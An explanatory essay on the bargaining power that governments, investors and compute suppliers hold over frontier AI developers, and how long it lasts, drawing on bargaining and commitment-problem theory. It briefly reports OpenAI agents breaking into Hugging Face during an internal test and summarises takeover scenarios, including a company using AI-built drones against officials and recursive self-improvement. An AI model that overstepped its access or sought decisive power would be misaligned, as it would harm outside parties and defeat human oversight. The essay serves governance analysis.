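# How governments, investors and compute suppliers can press frontier AI developers, and how long that power lasts

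## What frontier developers need from outsiders

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. These developers need very large amounts of compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs a model and the chips and data centres that supply it. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic alone had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a summary of the company's revised prospectus for investors. Developers also need investors, electricity, paying customers and governments that let them operate. Anyone who provides one of these things can ask for something in return, such as a safety test, a seat on the board or a promise about how the company will use its models.

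A lever is something that a developer needs and that an outsider can withhold, withdraw or make conditional. The lever holder is the government, investor or supplier that controls it. Suppose a bakery buys all its flour from one mill, and the mill's owner says she will keep delivering only if the baker installs sprinklers. Her lever is the flour. Its strength depends on each side's fallback, which is what that side is left with if they fail to agree. The baker may know of a second mill two hours away that charges more. The owner may have other bakeries waiting, or she may have no other buyer. The better a party's fallback, the stronger its position. If the baker builds his own mill before he has installed the sprinklers, the owner loses her lever.

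Some people expect that an AI developer, unlike an ordinary business, could become more powerful than its suppliers, investors and government combined. Decisive capability means AI so strong that whoever controls it could disregard or overpower every outside party. No company has shown such a capability, and people disagree about whether a single company ever will.

### From money to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company prepared for release in September 2026, is easier to trace than most models because OpenAI and the cloud company that hosted its training have each published some of the details. The papers for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 help where OpenAI has disclosed little.

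| Step | Who could refuse | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Investors, lenders, suppliers that also invest | The next expansion; finished models keep running |
| Chips | Chip designers, the manufacturer TSMC, governments that control exports | New computing capacity |
| Data centres and power | Cloud companies and their lenders, utilities, local authorities, voters | New sites; a cloud company could also interrupt work under way |
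| Training | The developer itself; the cloud company that hosts the run | The model in progress |
| Internal use | Hardly anyone outside, apart from the host | The developer's own work with the model |
| Customers | Cloud companies that resell the model, large buyers | Income |
| Legal permission | Governments and courts | Release, or access for certain users |

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports. A month earlier, Amazon had committed $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each. By the autumn, investors were more reluctant. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but it cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as worries grew about the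 cost of AI infrastructure. This reluctance affects what OpenAI can afford to build next, but it did not affect Astra, which already existed.

Developers can also raise money without giving investors a vote. Alongside Anthropic's listing, seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that these shares generally carry no voting rights. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who buy on these terms have most of their bargaining power before they pay.

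The chip supply depends on very few firms. Most of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and Anthropic tells its investors in a filing that plants elsewhere may not change this much in the foreseeable future. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports from the same filing that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Those shortages were not attempts to press developers, but they suggest that a deliberate refusal would leave a developer with fewer new machines, or delay them, while its installed chips kept working.

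OpenAI trained Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle's cloud contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). To build for OpenAI, Oracle had to raise money from investors, and in November 2026 it announced that it was raising $20 billion, about half in stock and half in debt. Oracle's lenders and shareholders therefore have indirect power over OpenAI. Developers also depend on others for land and electricity. Oracle reports that its next campus, in Shackelford County, has all its permits. Other builders may find permits harder to get, since American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities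 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Outsiders barely figure in the next stage, the training itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, held back larger runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the biggest of those on 28 August. OpenAI also judged Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability under its own rules, and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. It published its reasons for these decisions, but it made all of them itself, and its account mentions no outsider whose consent it needed.

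This matters most for internal use. A developer can use a new model for its own research before any customer has seen it, and that research may produce the next model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Even the boldest proposals in Congress may miss internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

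Customers matter again once a model is released. No single buyer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about a quarter, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, so one customer has little power alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more, because they resell Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud clients, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year came through them. Losing sales would not disable a model, but it would hurt Anthropic because, as Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, customers can leave at any time and the company would still have to pay its compute bills.

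Frontier developers need little legal permission to release a model in the United States. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before other trusted partners get it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. A House bill of 10 November would oblige developers to submit models to the National Security Agency before release, but would let them go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. So far it has only reached committee. The state still has some power over developers. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Jan Karstens, a software executive whom ITPro interviewed, recalls that the only way to comply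 in time was to switch the models off for everyone.

### Who owns and who buys

No developer fits the table exactly. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud and can fund much of its research from advertising, so several of the refusals above would barely affect it. But it has no factory for advanced chips, and it answers to the same governments. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* contrasts Google with Anthropic, which earns nearly all its revenue from AI and has no other business to support it in a bad year.

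Anthropic and OpenAI buy or rent much of what they use. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the computing power unused. (Press accounts of an earlier draft gave somewhat lower figures for Google and Microsoft.) Google and Amazon are also large shareholders, and all three suppliers compete with Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which trains rival models. Suppliers that are also rivals may press Anthropic for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies could favour their own models, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists access to computing capacity among the ways they could do so.

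Chinese developers face a different government, and they are shorter of chips than of money. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal writes that in China "there is little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command", though the interests of firms and state do not always overlap. Private money is available there too. In October 2026 DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round. Chips are harder to get because the United States restricts exports of advanced ones. Some restricted chips may still reach China, and prosecutors and journalists have had reason to investigate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that a Singapore data-centre company helped to supply them, and a push in Congress for tighter controls. American investors and cloud companies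 have little to withhold from Chinese developers they have never funded or supplied.

### Why press early

The simplest reason for outsiders to use these levers now is that they have little else. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that at most laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It counts something as control only if a person can still change the outcome by stepping in. The paper starts with a modest request, that companies publish who holds the power to stop a system, and leaves binding contracts and laws for later. If outsiders' levers weaken with time, that order has a drawback, because the contracts and laws are the steps that require outside pressure.

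A dispute about whom advanced AI should serve underlies the impatience. One camp would build safe AI first and take up that question afterwards. It argues that getting a system to do reliably what its operators intend is a technical problem, and much the same problem whatever the operators value. People also disagree, on moral and political grounds, about whose values should guide the system, and the camp doesn't expect them to agree before the next model is ready. Waiting for an answer would slow safety work and might give the lead to a developer that cares about neither safety nor whom AI serves. Once a safe system exists, people could take their time deciding whose values should guide it, perhaps with the system's help. Philosophers who write about the far future call such a period a "long reflection". The camp therefore wants outsiders to use whatever pressure they have today to make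 AI safe.

Critics reply that the first step may decide the second. Today a developer needs money, chips and buildings from people who can attach conditions. If it reaches decisive capability while the values question is still open, those who control the system will answer it, and everyone else will depend on their goodwill. A promise to consult the world later is weak protection, since a party that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. Segal warns that laboratories that achieved superintelligence, AI beyond human ability in every field, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, though he cautions that superintelligence is not a given. The critics want outsiders to secure a place in the later decision while they can still insist on one, even if nobody settles the values question this year.

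The record so far suggests that developers are coming to need outsiders more, whereas the critics' case depends on their coming to need them less. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That gave a company founded in 2021 a great deal of independence, but its commitments three months later were nearly seven times as large. A developer that must keep buying at this rate gives its suppliers and financiers more bargaining power each year, at least until its models can earn or do enough to replace them.

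What lever holders would ask for also matters. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Segal calls an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate others. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants society to receive something in return for public computing power, energy and contracts, but fears that governments could use the same bargain to politicize models or shelter favoured firms. The critics speak for people who have not been consulted, most of whom hold no lever and would have to rely on a government or company that does.

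## How to measure bargaining power

Anyone who holds a lever over a frontier developer can estimate its strength with four questions:

1. What would the developer lose if the holder pulled the lever?
2. How long would the developer need to replace what it lost?
3. What would pulling the lever cost the holder?
4. Does the developer believe that the holder would do it?

The answers depend on what is being demanded, so a government, investor or supplier with several demands should answer the questions separately for each. For example, a chip designer may have strong leverage over next year's training run but none over a model that already exists.

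Replacement time is how long a developer would need to find another source of a withdrawn input or adapt to working without it. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses it to explain why newspapers generally own their printing presses while book publishers generally hire theirs. A press owner's refusal to print would badly hurt a newspaper, which would miss the next day's edition, but would hardly hurt a book publisher, which can release a book a little late and have it printed anywhere in the country.

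Reaction time is how long a lever holder needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and affect the developer. A lever works only if its reaction time is shorter than the time the harm takes to happen. Suppose a chip designer needs two weeks to learn that a developer has broken a safety promise and three more to decide to stop deliveries, and the developer has four months' worth of chips in stock. The reaction time is then more than five months. Stopping deliveries might still prevent a training run planned for next year, but it would come too late for a model due out next month. If the developer finds another source of chips during those four months, the stoppage won't affect it.

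The harm to the party using its bargaining power is easy to underestimate. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would risk losing years of contracted payments and damage a company it partly owns. A government that blocks a model also takes it away from its own agencies and from voters who use it at work.

Whether a threat will be believed is harder to judge, because a holder who would never act still has reason to say that it would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. In his model, an announcement that a state loses nothing by making generally has no effect on the other side, because if it did, every state would make the toughest announcement available. In July 1914 the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister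 warned the German ambassador, and Berlin took little notice, although the Russians meant the warning.

A threat becomes more believable when the party making it does something a bluffer would not do. A cloud company could line up another tenant for the developer's machines, or a minister could publicly set a deadline and risk embarrassment if she lets it pass. But Fearon cautions that such signals can make a breakdown more likely, since they may leave both sides unable to back down. Demonstrating strength can also weaken it. Japan could not prove to Russia in 1904 how well it would fight without revealing how it planned to win. Similarly, a supplier that explains exactly which deliveries it would stop gives the developer time to stockpile.

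### Dividing the gains

Each side's fallback, meaning what it would get without a deal, can be used to estimate roughly what it will get from one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asks how much each of two people should expect to gain when both can benefit from cooperating. He measures each person's gain relative to what they would get without cooperating. He assumes, among other conditions, that they will not settle for a deal if another would make both better off, and that two people in identical positions get the same. From these conditions he proves that they will choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. If they can pay each other in money, both gain the same amount, so each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which is the joint value minus both fallbacks.

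Suppose a developer and a cloud supplier can create 100 in value together. Without a deal, the developer would have 10 and the supplier 20. The surplus from a deal is therefore 70, and an equal split gives each side a gain of 35. The supplier gets 20 + 35 = 55 and the developer gets 10 + 35 = 45. The product of the two gains is 1,225. If the supplier got 60 instead, the gains would be 40 and 30, and their product would fall to 1,200.

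Now the developer builds its own data centres, and its fallback rises to 70. The surplus shrinks to 10, and the supplier gets 20 + 5 = 25. That is less than half of what it got before, although it still offers the same machines and has the same fallback.

The general rule is

supplier's share = (joint value + supplier's fallback − developer's fallback) ÷ 2.

Each point added to the developer's fallback lowers the supplier's payoff by half a point, and each point added to the joint value raises it by half a point. Whether outsiders are gaining or losing power therefore depends largely on which of the two grows faster. If the developer's fallback rises to 70 but its growing needs double the value of the deal to 200, the supplier gets 75, well above the original 55. People who think outside power will grow expect something like this. Those who want outsiders to press early expect the developer's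 fallback to catch up.

The supplier can take part of its share as a condition on the developer instead of as money. Suppose an outside safety test costs the developer 15 and is worth 15 to the supplier. With a share of 55, the supplier can have the test and 40 in money. With a share of 25, it can still have the test but gets only 10 in money, and a supplier with shareholders may prefer to take all 25 in money.

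A serious objection to "fallback plus half" is that it may count fallbacks nobody would use. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue in *An outside option experiment* that an alternative affects the deal only if the bargainer would really leave for it, and their experiment favoured this prediction over the conventional one. Suppose both sides are equally patient and neither earns anything while the talks continue. They then split the 100 evenly, because neither would give up 50 for a fallback of 10 or 20. Once the developer's fallback reaches 70, it would leave rather than accept 50, so the supplier has to offer it 70 and keeps 30. The supplier's share falls from 50 to 30 under this rule, compared with a fall from 55 to 25 under Nash's.

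Under the Binmore rule, the supplier still loses ground as the developer's fallback improves, but the loss starts later. The fallback can rise from 10 to 50 without affecting the supplier, and each further point then takes a full point from the supplier. A supplier that watches only its current terms would see no decline until the developer was nearly ready to leave. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that when two sides take turns making offers, the result comes close to Nash's, provided one picks the right starting point for "no agreement". This suggests measuring what each side would live on during a dispute separately from what it would have after leaving for good. A developer with a year's cash and spare computing power may do well in a dispute even if it has nowhere else to go.

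Outsiders won't have exact figures for any of this. People who study foreign investment had the same difficulty, and some of them inferred bargaining power from the outcomes of negotiations. In *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, Fagre and Wells (1982) looked at the share of a local subsidiary that the foreign company kept, and found that it appeared to vary with the company's technology and the competition it faced. One could study AI deals in a similar way. The chip and cloud companies that accepted mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic seem to have had little power over how the company is run, unless they didn't want a say in it.

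### Whose investment is sunk

Bargaining power can shift after a contract is signed, because signing often leads one side to spend money it cannot get back. Klein and colleagues imagine a publisher who rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs of $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. Once the press is in place, the only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. The first publisher can now claim to be short of money and offer, say, $4,000. The owner would still earn more by accepting than by switching customers, so up to $2,000 of the daily rent is at risk.

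Economists call this hold-up, meaning that one side uses the other's sunk investment to rewrite the terms. The press owner can do it too, by threatening to remove the machine just before an edition. The threat works even if removal would break the contract and a court would forbid it, because the newspaper would suffer before the court could act. Companies protect themselves with long contracts, with spare equipment they would otherwise not need, or through vertical integration, which here means buying the press. The hope of future business also deters many partners from hold-up.

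Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies at Harvard, described a similar reversal between companies and states in his book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before it invests, a mining company can choose among several countries, so the host country has to offer it good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize the operation. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. In *The realist adjusts the sails*, a review of Vernon's work, Eden (2000) recounts how hosts begin to ask, "What have you done for me lately?" Shotts (2015) treats this as a hold-up problem and points out that the usual remedies are hard to apply to a sovereign state, whose politicians often have short time horizons.

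The pattern fits mines and oil wells better than factories. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the terms they got, but he did not find the built-in shift of power towards the host that is well documented for extractive industries. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, give some reasons. A company that keeps bringing in new technology keeps its host dependent. Mexico's government was strongest before foreign carmakers entered the country, and the carmakers gained power once local suppliers and customers relied on them. Allies also strengthen a company's position. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances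 in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

In AI, an investor's money is sunk on the day it pays, and afterwards it has only the rights it wrote into the deal. A cloud company sinks money into buildings and power lines, and its exposure depends on how much another tenant would pay to use them. If a developer pays rent of 100 and the next tenant would pay 90, the developer can force the rent down by at most 10. If demand for computing collapses and the next tenant would pay only 40, the cloud company could lose up to 60. Cloud companies are therefore fairly safe from hold-up while computing power is scarce, and can hold up developers instead. In a glut, developers could hold up cloud companies.

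Developers have sunk costs of their own, such as the engineering work that fits their software to one supplier's chips, and some owe rent for years on machines they may not use. Their models are easier to move, since a model is a set of files that can run elsewhere if suitable machines are free. A government usually invests little of its own money and, like Vernon's hosts, gains power over every data centre built on its territory. But developers also resemble the carmakers in Mexico because they keep releasing models that officials and businesses want, so a government may gain power over them while becoming less willing to use it.

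### When no promise is good enough

Nash's method assumes that the two sides will keep their agreement. *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, his later paper that adds threats to the theory, explicitly assumes that agreements are enforceable. The commitment problem arises when they are not. The side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to the terms, so the other may choose to fight now, despite the damage, rather than accept a bad deal later.

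Most of the theory comes from the study of war, where the puzzle is why two sides fight when both could gain by settling. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this to the old question of why strikes happen, since they cost employers and workers money they could have shared.

Suppose an outsider, such as a government, and a developer have 100 to divide in each of two periods. The government can act now by shutting some of the developer's data centres and dictating terms. In each period it then gets 55, the developer gets 25, and the disruption destroys the other 20. If the government waits, the developer becomes so strong that the government can get only 5 in the second period.

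| What the outsider does | First period | Second period | Total for the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts now | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Waits, and gets the whole first pie | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Waits, with 10 more in escrow | 100 | 5 + 10 | 115 |

Acting wastes 40 in total, so many deals would leave both sides better off. For example, they could agree on 56 for the government and 44 for the developer in each period, which would give them 112 and 88 in total instead of the 110 and 50 they get if the government acts. But nothing would stop the developer from handing over only 5 in the second period and keeping 95, so it can't credibly promise more than that. Even if it gave up the whole first pie, the government would get only 105 in total, so the government acts to get 110.

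Neither side in this example is malicious or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses the same point about states. In his account, a declining state may attack even when it has no fear of ever being attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general test, under which bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. Here the developer can secure 50 in total if the government acts now, and 95 in the second period alone if the government waits, so the shift is 45. The surplus is the 200 available over both periods, minus the 110 the government and the 50 the developer could secure in a fight, which leaves 40. Since the shift is larger than the surplus, no deal holds.

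A deal would be possible if the government lost power slightly more slowly or gained slightly less by acting. If it could still count on 12 in the second period, waiting would be worth up to 112. If acting secured it only 50 a period, the total of 100 would be less than the 105 it could get by waiting. Powell (2004) traces coups, secessionist civil wars and some wasteful political manoeuvres to the same combination of limited means to pay now, no way to commit to later payments and rapidly shifting power.

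The last row of the table shows one solution. The developer places 10 in escrow with a third party that must pay it to the government in the second period. The government can now count on up to 115, and since it needs only a little over 110, the developer can keep some of the first pie. The 10 has to come from outside the first pie, such as from the developer's savings. Otherwise, the government would get 90 now and 15 later, which still totals 105. The third party must also stay beyond the developer's control, which is hard to ensure if the developer is heading for decisive capability.

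Fearon mentions two other ways to avoid a fight. The rising side can give away part of its new strength so that the other side has less to fear. A developer might, for instance, let outsiders keep control of some of the chips it depends on. Or the declining side can commit itself to fight later, however much it would lose by doing so. Its power then does not fall, so it has no reason to fight now.

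Powell rejects indivisibility as a separate explanation for why two sides fight. Even when a dispute seems impossible to split, as when a company either releases a model or does not, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as a fight and avoid the damage, much as companies choose binding arbitration over a lawsuit. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

The commitment problem is mild for a developer as long as courts can make it keep its contracts, whereas the states in these models have no court above them. The problem becomes severe if the developer comes close to being able to ignore the courts. Governments are already a harder case, because one legislature often cannot bind the next. A developer that gives up control in return for a government's promise of restraint takes the same kind of risk as the outsider in the example. Rival states face the same problem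 as the states in the models. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

### What the models leave out

These calculations assume two parties, but a developer deals with dozens. If one of three cloud companies refuses to serve it, the other two may take the business, and the first will have lost revenue and achieved nothing. The first company then has very little bargaining power alone, however large its share of the developer's computing.

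Poor information also makes bargaining power hard to measure. Nash assumes that each side fully knows what the other wants, but a developer knows much more than outsiders about how capable its unreleased models are. It has reason to exaggerate their capabilities when it is raising money and to play them down when it fears intervention. In the two-period example, a government should look for a deal if it expects to keep 12 in the second period and act if it expects to keep 5, but nobody could measure a difference that small.

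Politics matters too, because a government consists of people and agencies that want different things. A minister who expects to leave office next year may care little about the second period. Powell describes how factions that cannot trust each other may lead their state into a war it would have avoided if united. Similarly, a government could use a lever, or decline to, because of a quarrel that has little to do with the developer.

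People also act from motives other than gain. Founders may prefer closing a company to handing it to someone they distrust, and officials may want to punish a company that defied them, as the Pentagon apparently did with Anthropic. In principle, an estimate of bargaining power can count such motives as gains or losses, but an outsider will seldom know how large to make them.

These figures are more useful for comparing levers, or for checking whether one is getting weaker, than for predicting who will give in. Even complete figures would not be enough to predict the outcome of a single case. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

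## When outside pressure would stop working

People who want outsiders to press developers early rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Developers need outsiders now.
2. Advanced AI can supply or replace what outsiders provide.
3. This will happen before outsiders act.
4. Outsiders cannot make a developer keep its promises afterwards.

Governments, investors and compute suppliers should therefore get what they want from developers while developers still need them. This would be less urgent if AI turned out to be a poor substitute for suppliers and investors, if developers took decades to become independent, or if courts could still enforce a contract against the strongest developer.

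### From one project's lead to one person's power

Much of the argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let one party dominate the world. He thought a project might gain such a lead if its AI improved so quickly that no rival had time to catch up.

Many people doubted that one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest. They expected AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution, with many companies and countries buying or stealing one another's ideas. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture but argued that one project could still win. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the leading power could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of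 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years, or even four months, might give as large an advantage as 30 years did then. A company could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret and living on investors' money. Others could join forces against it, but he expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He put the chance of some project gaining the ability to dominate at 30% or more.

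In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his earlier argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose a company has made 90 discoveries that no rival knows about. Rivals that make 30 discoveries a year are three years behind. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, rivals make 300 a year and are less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the company would now need 900 secret discoveries, which is very hard if most of its progress comes from ideas open to everyone. But if all companies keep everything secret, the lead stays the same in months, and each month represents more progress. The correction therefore matters less as a developer's own AI does more of its research in private. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing about 30% of the important research could probably gain a decisive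 advantage.

In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with the blogger Scott Alexander and others, a fictional American company pulls ahead by having its AI do the research. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, focuses more on who controls the leading AI. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. The paper argues that advanced AI could replace those people, allowing a small group or even one person to seize power in an established democracy. It considers company executives, heads of state and military officials the likeliest to try, and some of these people also have power over AI developers.

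### What developers could stop needing

Few dispute that developers need outsiders today, but the need is mutual. Segal points out that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. Advocates of early pressure can reply that governments will probably rely on these models more each year, so waiting will not make it easier to act.

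Whether AI can replace outsiders depends on what they provide. A developer's needs could fall in three ways, and each affects different levers.

| How the need falls | Levers that weaken | Levers that keep their force |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue pays for growth | Money from investors and lenders | Chips, data centres, power, legal permission; customers matter more |
| AI does the research | Customers, approval for release, anything that takes months to use | Chips, data centres and power, which may matter more |
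| The developer can resist force | Court orders and laws, and eventually all the others | Perhaps none |

The most ordinary way for a developer to escape outside pressure is to earn enough revenue to cover its spending, which is still far off. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, cites Anthropic's prospectus for sales of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, sales would take about 13 years to cover the company's spending commitments, but they are growing fast and were more than twelve times those of a year earlier.

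AI that does research replaces researchers, most of whom already work for the developer, but it does not make chips. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi observes that if AI could do most jobs, the amount of computing a party can run would become a main source of its economic power. Chip and cloud companies might then have more bargaining power. Customers and regulators who approve releases would have less, because the developer could profit from a model without releasing it.

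A developer would need far more advanced AI to resist force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, then other office work and finally physical labour. It raises trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, which disable key officials. For most of the scenario, the company depends on outsiders, who could refuse it money, land or machines. It succeeds because they keep supplying it until it is too strong to stop. A developer could also resist a weak state without weapons. Segal mentions that technology companies could cut such a state off from data, computing or models in a tax dispute.

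The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better AI would remove the need for outsiders. They compare AI to electricity and other technologies that changed society gradually. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that this leaves "many points of leverage" along the way. An AI that improves its own design would still face external limits. They note that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

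*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about cyberattacks, or about a developer that uses AI for its own research, than about a developer that wants to sell to hospitals or airports, which have to change how they work before they can use the product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone there having to adopt them. Chip factories limit both kinds of use, and no developer has shown that AI can replace them.

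### How much time outsiders have

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. On the central estimate, a government, investor or compute supplier that takes five months to react to Anthropic would now face as much progress in that time as it once faced in ten months.

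The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also cautioned that tasks with clear right answers may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

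After the pace doubles once, it could keep rising or level off. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new model. If each model halves the time needed for the next, later models take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the company would reach any number of generations within two years unless something stopped it. If AI halves the time only once, and later problems get harder as fast as the models improve, every later model takes 6 months. Both cases begin with 12 and 6 months, so METR's result fits either. The process of AI fully building its own successors is called recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that it might increase the risk of people losing control.

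METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but with low confidence. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear, because adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste.

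OpenAI's own research gives some support to both sides. By November 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. These figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. OpenAI warns that employees may also have changed which tasks they delegate. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. Most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people, according to the staff, although one specialist was not at all sure how long he would remain the better judge of ideas. In a survey of 101 research employees, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team, or 30% of its computing power,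 to keep the agents for three months. They seem to find computing power harder to give up than colleagues, which suggests that chip suppliers are not losing importance.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes from some of these data that popular forecasts are too fast. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted. Yet thezvi finds that, by METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, the world is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both can be right, since METR estimated how fast models improve on tasks that are easy to check, while Naam looked at how much messy work agents can finish. Naam's measure is better evidence of whether AI can replace people, and by that measure outsiders have more time to apply pressure.

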